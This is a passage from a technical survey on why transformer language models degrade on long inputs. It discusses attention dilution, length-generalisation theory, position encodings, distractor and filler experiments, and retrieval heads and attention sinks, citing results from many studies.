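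Both frameworks assume that attention does not become diluted as inputs grow. Zhou and colleagues allow infinite weights, which keep the softmax sharp at any length, and Huang and colleagues multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. The frameworks therefore describe which tasks would generalise to longer inputs if attention stayed sharp. The task with the e's has no C-RASP program even under this assumption, so sharper attention alone is unlikely to solve it.

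### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem guarantees success beyond some training length but does not give that length. To learn the right program, a model needs, for each wrong candidate, at least one training input on which the two programs give different answers. For example, "more than 1,000 a's" and "more than 1,001 a's" agree on every string shorter than 1,001 symbols. Adding a digit to the threshold barely lengthens the program but makes the shortest distinguishing string about ten times longer.

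*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers.

1. They take any polynomial equation and write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of its different symbols solve the equation.
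2. If a sufficient training length were computable, one could test every string up to a computable length and find out whether the program accepts anything, and so whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers.
3. Yuri Matiyasevich had already proved that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

This result concerns the worst program of each size, so many individual tasks may need only short training inputs. Transformers that calculate with a fixed number of bits correspond to a smaller class of programs. For these, Yang and colleagues prove that training inputs of length exponential in the program's size are enough, and that some programs need inputs that long.

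Making the model larger does not remove the need for longer training inputs. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could generalise to 60 digits.

Length generalisation also depends on the number of training examples. Parity has no C-RASP program unless the number of ones is capped, in which case the program can list every even number up to the cap. C-RASP therefore predicts that transformers trained on short inputs should also solve capped parity on longer ones, but trained transformers fail even when the cap is about 50.

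Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, offer an explanation based on program size. A program for "more than $k$ ones" only has to contain the number $k$, which takes about $\log k$ digits, whereas their program for capped parity grows in proportion to $k$. They prove that the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the program, where the previous bound was doubly exponential. The number needed is therefore at most polynomial in $k$ for the threshold task, but could be exponential in $k$ for capped parity. Consistent with this, the transformers in their experiments were near-perfect on the threshold task and failed on capped parity at moderate values of $k$. But the result is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that capped parity needs so many examples.

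### Why depending on few tokens can help

Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, find that models cope better with longer inputs when each output depends on fewer earlier tokens. If attention must spread out, one might instead expect the worst failures on tasks where the answer depends on only a few tokens.

Golowich and colleagues trained models to give the parity of a few bits in a sequence, each preceded by a special marker, and ignore the rest. The training sequences had 20 to 50 tokens, and the test sequences had up to 500. Models trained with at most 8 marked bits were almost perfect at 500 tokens. Models trained with up to 10 or 12 were still nearly perfect at the training lengths, but did worse on long sequences as the number of marked bits rose. Models made errors even on short sequences if these had more marked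 bits than in training.

A second experiment showed a similar pattern in natural text. When a model trained on 64-token passages was given 128-token passages, its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, fell from 17.6 to 14.7. A model trained on 128 tokens reached 14.5. Five of the 64 more distant tokens accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In both experiments, training with gaps in the position numbers had prepared the models for larger distances.

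These findings seem to contradict the dilution proofs, but the two sets of theorems rest on different assumptions.

| | Dilution proofs | Golowich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Stay between fixed limits | Can be minus infinity, which gives a weight of exactly zero |
| Relevant tokens | Can be anywhere | Lie within a fixed distance of one another |
| Other tokens | Any tokens | Independent random draws |
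| Conclusion | Every weight shrinks to zero as length grows | Average error is limited at a chosen longer length |

The difference in the scores matters most. Golowich and colleagues assume that some attention function solves the task at every length with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$. If the group of relevant tokens is equally likely to be anywhere in the input, a model trained perfectly on lengths up to $T$ then has an average error at length $T'$ of at most

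$$T^2\,T'^3\,\varepsilon$$

If all irrelevant tokens have scores of minus infinity, $\varepsilon$ can be zero, and the model is right at every length. With bounded scores, dilution generally prevents $\varepsilon$ from staying near zero as the input grows. The formula multiplies $\varepsilon$ by about 300 billion when the input goes from 50 tokens to 500, so even a tiny error makes the guarantee useless. Golowich and colleagues did not try to tighten the formula, and their trained models did much better than it guarantees.

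Golowich and colleagues also compare tasks that need few tokens with tasks that need many, while the dilution proofs follow one task as the input grows. A model can find a task that depends on two tokens easier than one that depends on twelve and still fail at it once the input is long enough. Dilution need not be severe at 500 tokens, since a head with a spread of 10 can still put up to 98% of its attention on one token.

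The markers also help, because a head can detect a marked bit without using the rest of the sequence, but whether an item is the largest depends on all the others. This may partly explain why the network of Veličković and colleagues was right only 70% of the time with 512 items, although it was also much simpler.

### Positions the model never saw

A longer input contains positions, and distances between tokens, that were absent from training. If a model learns a separate vector for each position and trains on 50 tokens, it has no trained vector for position 51. Many open models instead use *rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which rotates parts of each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so the effect of position on the attention score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Some parts rotate so slowly that they complete only a fraction of a turn within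 the training length, so longer inputs produce angles that did not occur in training.

Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, study an attention head that uses only the positions of tokens, not their content. They fit it to a task at a short length and calculate where it would attend in a longer input. With rotary encoding, a head that attends to the previous token still does so at every new position, because the distance is always one. In their copying task, the target is half the sequence length away, so the distance grows from 10 in a sequence of 20 tokens to 20 in a sequence of 40, and the head finds none of the new targets.

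Across 2,625 measurements on trained models, this calculation perfectly separated the combinations of task and encoding that generalised to longer inputs from those that did not. However, Han and colleagues exclude tasks in which the model can recognise the target by its content, and most searches for evidence are of this kind.

Small errors in position can also become large. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, analyse a one-layer transformer that must return the bit at a given position $k$. Position $k$ should get the highest score. The score of a position $s$ steps away, minus the score of position $k$, is

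$$s\,(2ak^2+bk+c)+s^2(ak+d)$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are combinations of trained weights. The difference should be negative for every $s$ other than zero. But $k^2$ multiplies $a$, so an error in $a$ that does no harm at position 50 has 100 times the effect in that term at position 500.

Among all parameter settings within fixed limits, the proportion that solve the lookup task exactly shrinks like $1/n^3$ as the input length $n$ grows. For the simpler task of returning the first bit, the proportion does not shrink towards zero. Zhu and Chiang trained models on up to 51 bits and tested them at ten times that length. Accuracy was 100% on the first-bit task but only 60% on the lookup task, where guessing gives 50%. These models already multiplied their attention scores by $\log n$ to counter dilution. Changing the position terms so that the $k^2$ error no longer grew with the input raised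 lookup accuracy to 85%, which suggests that this error was a major cause of the failure.

### Too little practice with distant text

Predicting the next token often requires only nearby text, so models could fail even within the training length because they have had little practice using distant text. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often nearby text is enough.

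Researchers collected cases in which a model gave the true next token a probability at least 20 percentage points higher than its second choice. They then hid all but the most recent tokens and revealed earlier ones until the model again predicted the true token with that lead. The texts included government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, and the three models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. For sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. In the long documents, cases became about three to four times rarer with each doubling of the context they needed.

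These figures may overstate how local language is. Vakilian and colleagues left out tokens that the models could not predict confidently from the full text, and some of those may depend on distant passages that the models failed to use. They also found that the amount of context needed was much more evenly distributed under a stricter test, which required the probabilities of all possible next tokens to closely match those from the full text. Still, they argue that training on mostly local predictions biases models towards nearby text, and report that raising the probability of tokens made more likely by distant text improved answers to questions about long documents.

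Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of training data directly. In the sum 381 + 619, a carry passes through all three digits, but carries in random sums rarely travel far. Models trained on random sums, with labelled digits and answers in the usual order, failed on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. When the researchers made short and long carries equally common in the training sums, without changing the attention formula, the models generalised even to these hard sums. Ordinary text may create a similar problem if long-range dependencies are too rare to stop models from learning a shortcut that uses only nearby words.

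### Telling the causes apart

Each cause suggests a different repair. If the cause is unfamiliar rotary angles, changing the angles should help even without retraining. If it is dilution, sharper attention should help, and if it is lack of practice, different training data should help.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the first two repairs to models with 345 million parameters, trained on inputs of about 8,000 tokens (8K). It tests these models on inputs of up to 512K tokens, using tasks from RULER, a collection of artificial long-input tests. The table shows how often models with ordinary full attention found a single hidden item.

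| Position encoding | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rotary, rescaled after training | 100% | 99% | 92% | 74% | 44% |
| Rotary without slow rotations | 100% | 99% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Rotary without slow rotations, with sharper attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The rotary model's accuracy collapses too suddenly at 16K for dilution to explain, since doubling the input raises the margin needed for a fixed share of attention by only about 0.7. Rescaling the angles with YaRN restored most of the accuracy, but YaRN also sharpens attention slightly, so this result alone does not isolate the cause. The model without slow rotations is a cleaner comparison. Its remaining rotations each complete at least one full turn every 4,096 tokens, so a longer input brings no new angles, and the model still found the item 99% of the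 time at 16K.

That model failed later, and dilution better explains its failure. Between 8K and 64K tokens, the average entropy of its attention, which measures how widely the weights are spread, rose from 4.44 to 7.07. This is equivalent to going from an even split among 85 tokens to an even split among nearly 1,200. Multiplying the queries by a factor that grows slowly with position, and reaches only 1.21 at 64K, raised accuracy at that length from 1% to 100%. This change only sharpens attention, so it could work only if the heads that find the item still scored it highly.

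The repair worked less well on harder tasks. With several keys in the text, accuracy at 64K rose from 0% to 83%. When the model had to trace a chain of variable assignments, accuracy at 64K rose from 0% to 21%, though it had been only 54% at 8K.

Stable attention does not ensure that a model can find an item in a longer input either. Hu and colleagues also tested models that select a limited number of text blocks and attend only to those. In one of them, Native Sparse Attention, entropy changed by only 0.31 between 8K and 64K, compared with 2.64 for full attention. But the sparse model's success at finding the single item fell from 89% at 8K to 25% at 32K.

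The reason appears to be that Native Sparse Attention ranks blocks poorly. At least one of its layers ranked a block containing the evidence first in 29% of tests at 8K and 10% at 64K. In HiLS, a similar model that selects blocks differently, the figures were 97% and 98%, and HiLS still found the item 99% of the time at 512K. Native Sparse Attention ranked the evidence poorly even at its training length, so longer inputs worsened an existing weakness.

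All the models had the same training data, 5% of which was retrieval tasks, so differences in retrieval practice cannot explain why some did better than others. The comparison also does not show how they would have done after training on ordinary text alone.

More training on short inputs can reduce a model's accuracy on long ones. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, the average accuracy over three tasks of a version of HiLS without position encoding rose from 82% to 89% at 8K but fell from 42% to 1% at 128K. A token's exact position also became easier to read from the model's internal vectors. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had come to rely on patterns of position that hold only within the training length.

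## What happens when only the surrounding text changes

An experiment can separate the effect of length from that of competing text by keeping the question and the evidence identical and changing only the text around them. Chroma's *Context Rot* found in 2025 that the scores of 18 models tended to fall as inputs grew. But experiments that change only the surrounding text have led to opposite conclusions about the cause, either that length lowers scores by itself or that competing text lowers them and length has almost no effect.

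### The same question with more padding

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. For example, one paragraph states that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, another states that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the question is whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. The names are random, so a model cannot know the answer from its training. The two paragraphs total about 250 tokens, and the researchers padded the input to as many as 3,000. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%, although all five accepted much longer inputs.

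Levy and colleagues used three kinds of padding. The first was further copies of the same two paragraphs, so the models had no irrelevant text to search through or ignore. Accuracy still fell in every model, though less in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other two were paragraphs from other questions of the same type and passages from unrelated books. Of these two, the book passages lowered accuracy more in most models, although the researchers had expected them to be easier to ignore.

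That result may be weaker evidence against competing text as the cause than it seems, because the researchers had left out every paragraph that mentioned a person or thing from the question. The similar paragraphs therefore resembled the evidence but never offered a rival answer to the question, and later experiments suggest that rival answers matter a great deal.

Some of the errors were failures to find the evidence. When asked to reason step by step, models given longer inputs more often left out one of the two facts, and they were wrong more often when they did. Accuracy also fell much further when padding separated the two paragraphs than when they were side by side. Other errors had little to do with finding the evidence. With longer inputs, models more often replied that the text did not contain enough information, or favoured "false" although half the correct answers were "true".

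### Reciting the evidence and still failing

Du and colleagues tried to rule out failures to find the evidence by putting it in one block at the start of the input, followed by padding and then the question. Their tasks were adding up three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and short programming exercises (HumanEval). They ran their word-for-word recitation test separately.

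With Paul Graham's essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%. On the task with variables, its accuracy fell 59 points from 96% within the first 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell only 8 points. Overall, Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9% to 85% despite successful recitation.

They then removed possible causes one at a time. The table gives the losses of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with about 30,000 tokens of padding.

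| Order of the input | What still differs from the short input | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, spaces, question | Length and distance | At least 7 points on every task, 48 for Llama on the variables |
| Spaces, evidence, question | Length | Up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral |
| Evidence, masked essays, question | Distance | 8 to 50 points |

Masking gives the padding an attention weight of exactly zero, as the causal mask does for later tokens, while the evidence and the question keep the position numbers they would have in the long input. With the padding masked, Llama still lost 50 points on the variables task and 21 on MMLU. Dilution cannot explain these losses, because the softmax contains the same tokens as in the short input. On the programming exercises, Llama lost 50 points with masked padding but only 19 with visible spaces. Hiding the padding should have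 made the task easier, so masking may itself cause some of the loss.

Larger commercial models lost less accuracy with 30,000 spaces. GPT-4o's accuracy did not change on the variables task, and it fell by 1 point on MMLU and 7 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. The exception was a Claude Sonnet model, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 82% to about 15%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so this model probably often failed to give a usable answer, which is a different problem from reasoning less well.

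As a remedy, Du and colleagues ask the model to copy out the relevant text, then start a new prompt with only that text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. But accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% without any padding, so part of the benefit probably comes from restating the problem. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about collections of documents. The remedy removes length and distracting text together, so its success doesn't show which of the two lowers accuracy. It also fails if the model cannot find the evidence to copy.

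### Neutral text and rival answers

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the task of finding evidence. Each input contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for that code. The input's length and the statement's position stay fixed while the rest of the text changes. That text is neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing statements in the same form. Each competing statement is about a noun drawn at random from a list of 51, so some give the river a different code.

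Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and measured the loss as

$$\text{loss}=\log\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{long}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct code. A loss of 0.69 means that this probability has halved. The losses below are medians for Qwen2.5-1.5B at about 32,000 tokens. The accuracy ranges cover the three neutral fillers in the first two rows, and lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in the last.

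| Surrounding text | Loss | Probability of the right code divided by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.004 | 1.004 | 96–99% |
| Neutral, masked | 1.20 | 3.3 | 48–54% |
| Competing | 4.76 | 117 | 11–21% |

Neutral filler had just as little effect on three other models, though Liu tested them only up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo 2 1B, whose accuracy fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

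Rival codes for the same noun caused nearly all the loss in accuracy. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens that happened to contain no rival, accuracy was 97% to 100%, although even a 512-token input contains about 40 statements in the same form. With at least one rival, accuracy was 25% to 52%.

In these cases, as Liu describes the task, nothing in the input shows which code for the river is correct. A model that found every code would still have to guess, and would be right half the time with one rival code and a quarter of the time with three. The measured accuracies are close to these rates. The experiment therefore shows that contradictions lower accuracy, but not that the model failed to find the evidence. A better test of searching would mark the correct statement, for example with a later date.

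The experiment also doesn't show what effect a very large number of similar statements would have without a contradiction. Every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, so Liu could measure the effect of similarity by itself only in shorter inputs.

### How much attention the evidence keeps

Liu also recorded attention in the same trials. For each model and setting, Liu selected the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short input and calculated $a^*$, the average share of their attention that goes from the last token of the question to the evidence. $a^*$ was 51% to 77% in the short inputs, depending on the model, and 17% to 31% with competing text.

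Over 126,473 trials, $\log(1/a^*)$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of the input length explained 2% to 8%. This supports the extreme-value account, in which a few high-scoring distractors matter more than the bulk of the text. The fitted slopes imply that halving the attention on the right code divides its probability by 2.6 to 16, depending on the model, rather than by 2, as it would if the probability were proportional to the attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention fell to about 35%, and then rose steeply.

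These results do not show that lost attention caused the errors. A rival code draws attention away from the evidence but also supplies a wrong answer, and Liu did not change the attention directly to see whether the answers improved. In inputs without a rival, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. The small figure for length also depends on the design, because the main analysis covered only 512 to 2,048 tokens, a range too narrow to show much effect. But an analysis of two models at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens gave similar results, with attention explaining about a third of the variance and length 2% to 3%.

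### Does masked text measure length?

Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with two models and found the same kind of loss, 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. But in the search for a code, masking the filler lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower the score at all. The input is equally long in both cases, so length cannot account for the difference.

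Liu attributes the damage to gaps that masking creates and that don't occur in training. In ordinary text, a token at position 30,000 can attend to every earlier position. With masking, the question can attend to the distant evidence but not to the thousands of positions between them. This is a variant of the problem of untrained positions. Masking may also stop the tokens in between from relaying the evidence to the question. The damage varies by model and was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

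Du and colleagues' masked results are therefore weak evidence about length. Spaces are also a doubtful substitute for neutral text. Liu compared several kinds of padding on MMLU, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4,096-token inputs.

| Padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

Thousands of spaces in a row did far more harm than thousands of words, perhaps because models rarely see such input. But rarely seen input cannot fully explain the losses in the earlier study, since Llama and Mistral generally did better with spaces than with Graham's essays. The essays are ordinary text with no rival answers, so the losses with them are still evidence that unrelated text can impair reasoning.

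The two studies overlap less than their titles suggest. Liu's finding that length does little harm comes from one artificial search task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Liu did not test visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens on MMLU, and accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

### A few misleading passages

Competing text can hurt a model's performance even when the question is still answerable. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave models a question, one Wikipedia passage with the answer, and enough other text to bring the input to a fixed length of 128,000 tokens. They varied how much of that other text was hard distractors, which are passages on the same topic that do not contain the answer. The remaining filler was either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated sentences about grass and sky.

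The first few hard distractors caused most of the drop in performance. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, raising the share of hard distractors from zero to 10% caused 58% of the total drop. If every distractor did equal harm, that increase would have caused 10% of it. Most, but not all, other combinations of model, question set and length showed the same pattern.

Gao and colleagues explain this with the softmax. Suppose there are $N$ other passages, each as long as the right one, and a share $p$ of them are hard distractors. If the right passage scores $\Delta_h$ above a hard distractor and $\Delta_e$ above an easy one, its share of attention is

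$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+N\left[(1-p)\,e^{-\Delta_e}+p\,e^{-\Delta_h}\right]}$$

In the heads of Llama 3.1 8B that retrieve information, the measured $\Delta_h$ was about 2 to 3 and the measured $\Delta_e$ was about 7 to 10. They differed by 5.83 on average, so a token in a hard distractor receives about $e^{5.83}\approx 340$ times as much attention as one in an easy distractor. The table applies the formula to 1,000 passages, with $\Delta_h = 2.5$ and $\Delta_e = 8.3$.

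| Share of hard distractors | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the right passage | 80% | 48% | 11% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Removing half the hard distractors from an input full of them therefore recovers almost none of the lost accuracy. Sharpening attention by lowering the trained Llama model's softmax temperature to 0.9 reduced accuracy at every share of hard distractors. The researchers suggest that the rest of the network had adapted to the original temperature.

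Another of their experiments supports the view that length matters. They started with 131,000 tokens, 20% of them hard distractors and the rest random passages, and removed only random passages until 27,000 tokens were left. Accuracy rose even though the amount of hard-distractor text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. Until the input was down to 47,000 tokens, the gain was about the same as in a parallel experiment that removed hard distractors instead.

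The formula does not predict this improvement, because it gives the right passage 5.7% of the attention with 200 hard distractors, whether or not there are also 800 easy ones. Random passages may score higher than the repeated sentences used for that estimate, which would explain part of the gain. But Gao and colleagues also shortened inputs while keeping the proportion of hard distractors fixed, and accuracy again depended mainly on length. In that experiment, an input of 27,000 tokens with 80% hard distractors did better than one of 131,000 tokens with 20%, although both contained a similar amount of misleading text. For these models, unrelated text lowers accuracy when the input also contains misleading passages.

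### More items or more words

In some tasks, nearly the whole input is evidence. To count the positive reviews among 500, a model must judge every one. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on eight tasks of this kind, such as counting reviews or adding up the answers to arithmetic problems. The tests used only items that every model had handled correctly when given alone. Success rates dropped noticeably above 200 items, and at 2,000 items every model succeeded less than 20% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average success rates over all input sizes, at 82% and 80%.

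To separate the effect of the number of items from that of length, the researchers added irrelevant sentences to each item, which increased its average length from 136 tokens to 326. For the same number of items, the success rate hardly changed. Success had a correlation of -0.61 with the number of items and -0.37 with total length, but length had no significant correlation when the number of items was fixed. These tests left out the most expensive models, including GPT-5, and went up to 1,000 items.

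Small, independent errors can produce a steep decline even if attention does not fail. A model that judges each item correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, gets all of 1,000 items right only 37% of the time, and all of 2,000 only 14%. But such errors are not the whole explanation, because several models got dozens of items wrong in a typical failed run. Chen and colleagues show that adding items does more harm than adding filler, but not whether the cause is the extra work or the extra similarity, because each added item also resembles the others.

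### When the question shares no words with the evidence

In Liu's task, the question repeats the evidence almost word for word, which makes a high attention score easy to get. The NoLiMa test (2025) removes this overlap by using pairs such as Dresden and the Semper Opera House. It inserts the evidence at 26 positions in a longer text, or 11 at the greatest lengths, and compares the results with a base score from inputs of at most 1,000 tokens. A model's effective length is the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of its base score. The first 12 models tested all had advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens, and their scores fell noticeably as the input grew.

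*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small open models on NoLiMa and QA-1, a set of more direct questions about documents.

| Model and test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
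| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, both models kept nearly 90% of their score on QA-1. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half of its score and Qwen3-4B lost almost nine-tenths. Both models already scored low on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens. Adjusting the position encoding to favour text relevant to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7% to 56.5% at that length, so it had often known the necessary facts, such as where the opera house is, but failed to pick out the relevant sentence.

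A weak cue makes long inputs harder to handle because it leaves a smaller margin. In the worst case, each tenfold increase in length requires another 2.3 points of margin, so losing 2.3 points because the words do not match cuts the usable input length to a tenth.

This also helps reconcile the findings about neutral text. Filler can be harmless when the question repeats the evidence's wording, but the same filler can do harm when the link is indirect, because its score is then closer to the evidence's. Liu's results justify the claim that, for finding evidence, added length does little harm only when the cue is strong and nothing contradicts it.

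### Reasoning after unrelated text

Difficulty finding evidence cannot explain every loss of accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put extracts from Shakespeare's plays before a problem and left the problem intact at the end of the input. The added text is visible and natural, and contains no rival answer. All five models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The table shows their results on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

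| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | -43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | -32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | -51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | -14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | -21% |

Gemini solved ten fewer problems, which could be chance, but every model did worse. On difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond), Gemini's accuracy did not change, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. In repeated runs on 30 of the mathematics problems, accuracy fell mainly on those of medium and high difficulty.

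These results are better evidence about reasoning than the masking experiments, because they involve no gaps in position or long runs of spaces. They leave little doubt that unrelated text can lower accuracy even when the model does not have to search for anything. The drop varies so much between models that it cannot depend on length alone.

The shorter traces suggest that the added text does harm by making the models check their work less. Rodionov and colleagues found no sign in the traces that the models had misunderstood the problem or confused it with the plays. In Qwen3-32B, the added text shortened the reasoning up to the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it, where the model checks its work, by 36%.

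They then tested whether the added text makes the model stop. They took reasoning traces the model had written for the long inputs, cut off the last 64 tokens and let it write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the input. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The problem and the earlier reasoning stayed the same, so the unrelated text made the model more likely to stop checking.

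## Measuring attention to the evidence inside a model

When a model's weights are public, researchers can record every attention score while the model answers a question. They can check whether the evidence scored higher than the other text, how much attention weight it got, and how much of a layer's output came from it. These measurements can differ, because evidence with the highest score may still supply only a small part of the output.

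### Retrieval heads

Most attention heads never search the whole input. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the ones that do. They hid sentences, such as one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked models to retrieve them. A head got credit for each token in the hidden sentence that it attended to most while the model was writing that same token. Its *retrieval score* was the fraction of the sentence's tokens it got credit for, so nine out of ten gave a score of 0.9. Wu and colleagues called heads that averaged more than 0.1 *retrieval heads*, and only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold. Between 45% and 73% of heads, depending on the model, scored zero.

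Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, pushed every model's score on the test below 50%, while switching off random heads lowered scores much less. With some retrieval heads off, a model might recall the sandwich but not the park, and with all of them off, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. When models invented an answer with every head on, the retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the input. When they copied the wrong passage, the heads were attending to the wrong sentences.

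Retrieval heads largely exist before a model trains on long texts. Wu and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of scores in base models and their long-input versions. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that long-text training raised the average number of retrieval heads in one small model from four to seven and kept all the original ones.

The retrieval score only counts copying, so it could miss a head that connects Dresden with the Semper Opera House. *DySCO* (2026) instead uses heads selected by how much they attend from the question to relevant text in realistic tasks. The number of heads that matter also depends on the definition. *RedKnot* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running models more efficiently, classes 12% to 15% of heads as needing the whole input. Under any of these definitions, an average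 over all heads mostly reflects heads that do not locate the evidence.

### Attention sinks

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even if nothing in the input is relevant to that head. Many heads then put most of the weight on the first token, which serves as an *attention sink*. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this keeps the model from mixing information across tokens too much. It can do so because the first token adds little to the output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens.

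Sinks make attention shares hard to interpret. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on the sink, 10% on the evidence and 10% on everything else. If the sink's value vector is close to zero and the others are of similar size, the evidence supplies about half of the head's output despite its 10% share. For this reason, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) removes the sinks before calculating shares for the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. Liu left the sinks in when measuring attention, and those measurements predicted losses trial by trial.

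In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), models that put a larger share of their attention on the first 100 tokens tended to do better on long inputs, so a strong sink is not itself a sign of failure. This share explained 38% of the variance in the models' results.

### More rivals, even if each is weaker

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background text. In all four models they examined, the fact's tokens fell in the attention ranking and received less weight. Each background token became less likely to outrank a token of the fact, but more of them did so because there were more of them in total.

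They describe this with a simple formula. If $K$ of $L$ tokens are useful, and each of the others has a probability $p$ of outscoring the weakest useful one, then a head must keep on average

$$K+(L-K)\,p$$

of the top-ranked tokens to include all the useful ones. With 5 useful tokens, an input of 1,000 tokens and $p=2\%$, it must keep about 25. With 4,000 tokens, it must keep about 45 even if $p$ has fallen to 1%.

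### One document among ten thousand

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues tracked the evidence inside a model on much longer inputs in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). They trained BlockSearch, a version of the open model Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, to find the document that answers a question. Each document has at most 300 tokens and a random four-digit code, and the model answers by writing that document's code. The model was trained on inputs of 256 documents and tested on inputs of up to 10,000, or about 950,000 tokens.

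The design rules out unfamiliar positions as a cause of failure. Position numbers restart with every document and the question always begins at position 300, so adding documents introduces no new positions. Tokens in one document cannot attend to other documents, so a document's keys do not depend on the rest of the input.

The researchers measured attention at the last token before the answer, mainly in layer 19 of 28, where the model selects the first digit. An attention layer's output is a sum over tokens, so they could split it exactly into a vector from the right document and a vector from everything else. The right document's share is the length of its vector divided by the length of the whole output. The table gives results for MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions. The last three rows are medians.

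| Documents in the input | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model names the right document | 95.8% | 75.2% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| Attention weight on it | 82% | 48% | 10% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Its share of the layer's output | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
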